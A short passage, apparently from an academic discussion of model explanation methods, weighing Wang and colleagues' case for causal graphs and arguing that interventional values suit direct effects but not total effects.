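Wang and colleagues argue that a graph is needed because existing methods already make causal assumptions without stating them. Interventional values, for example, treat the inputs as if none influenced another. This is a good objection to using interventional values to draw conclusions about total effects, but not to using them for direct effects, because the inputs do not influence one another inside the program.
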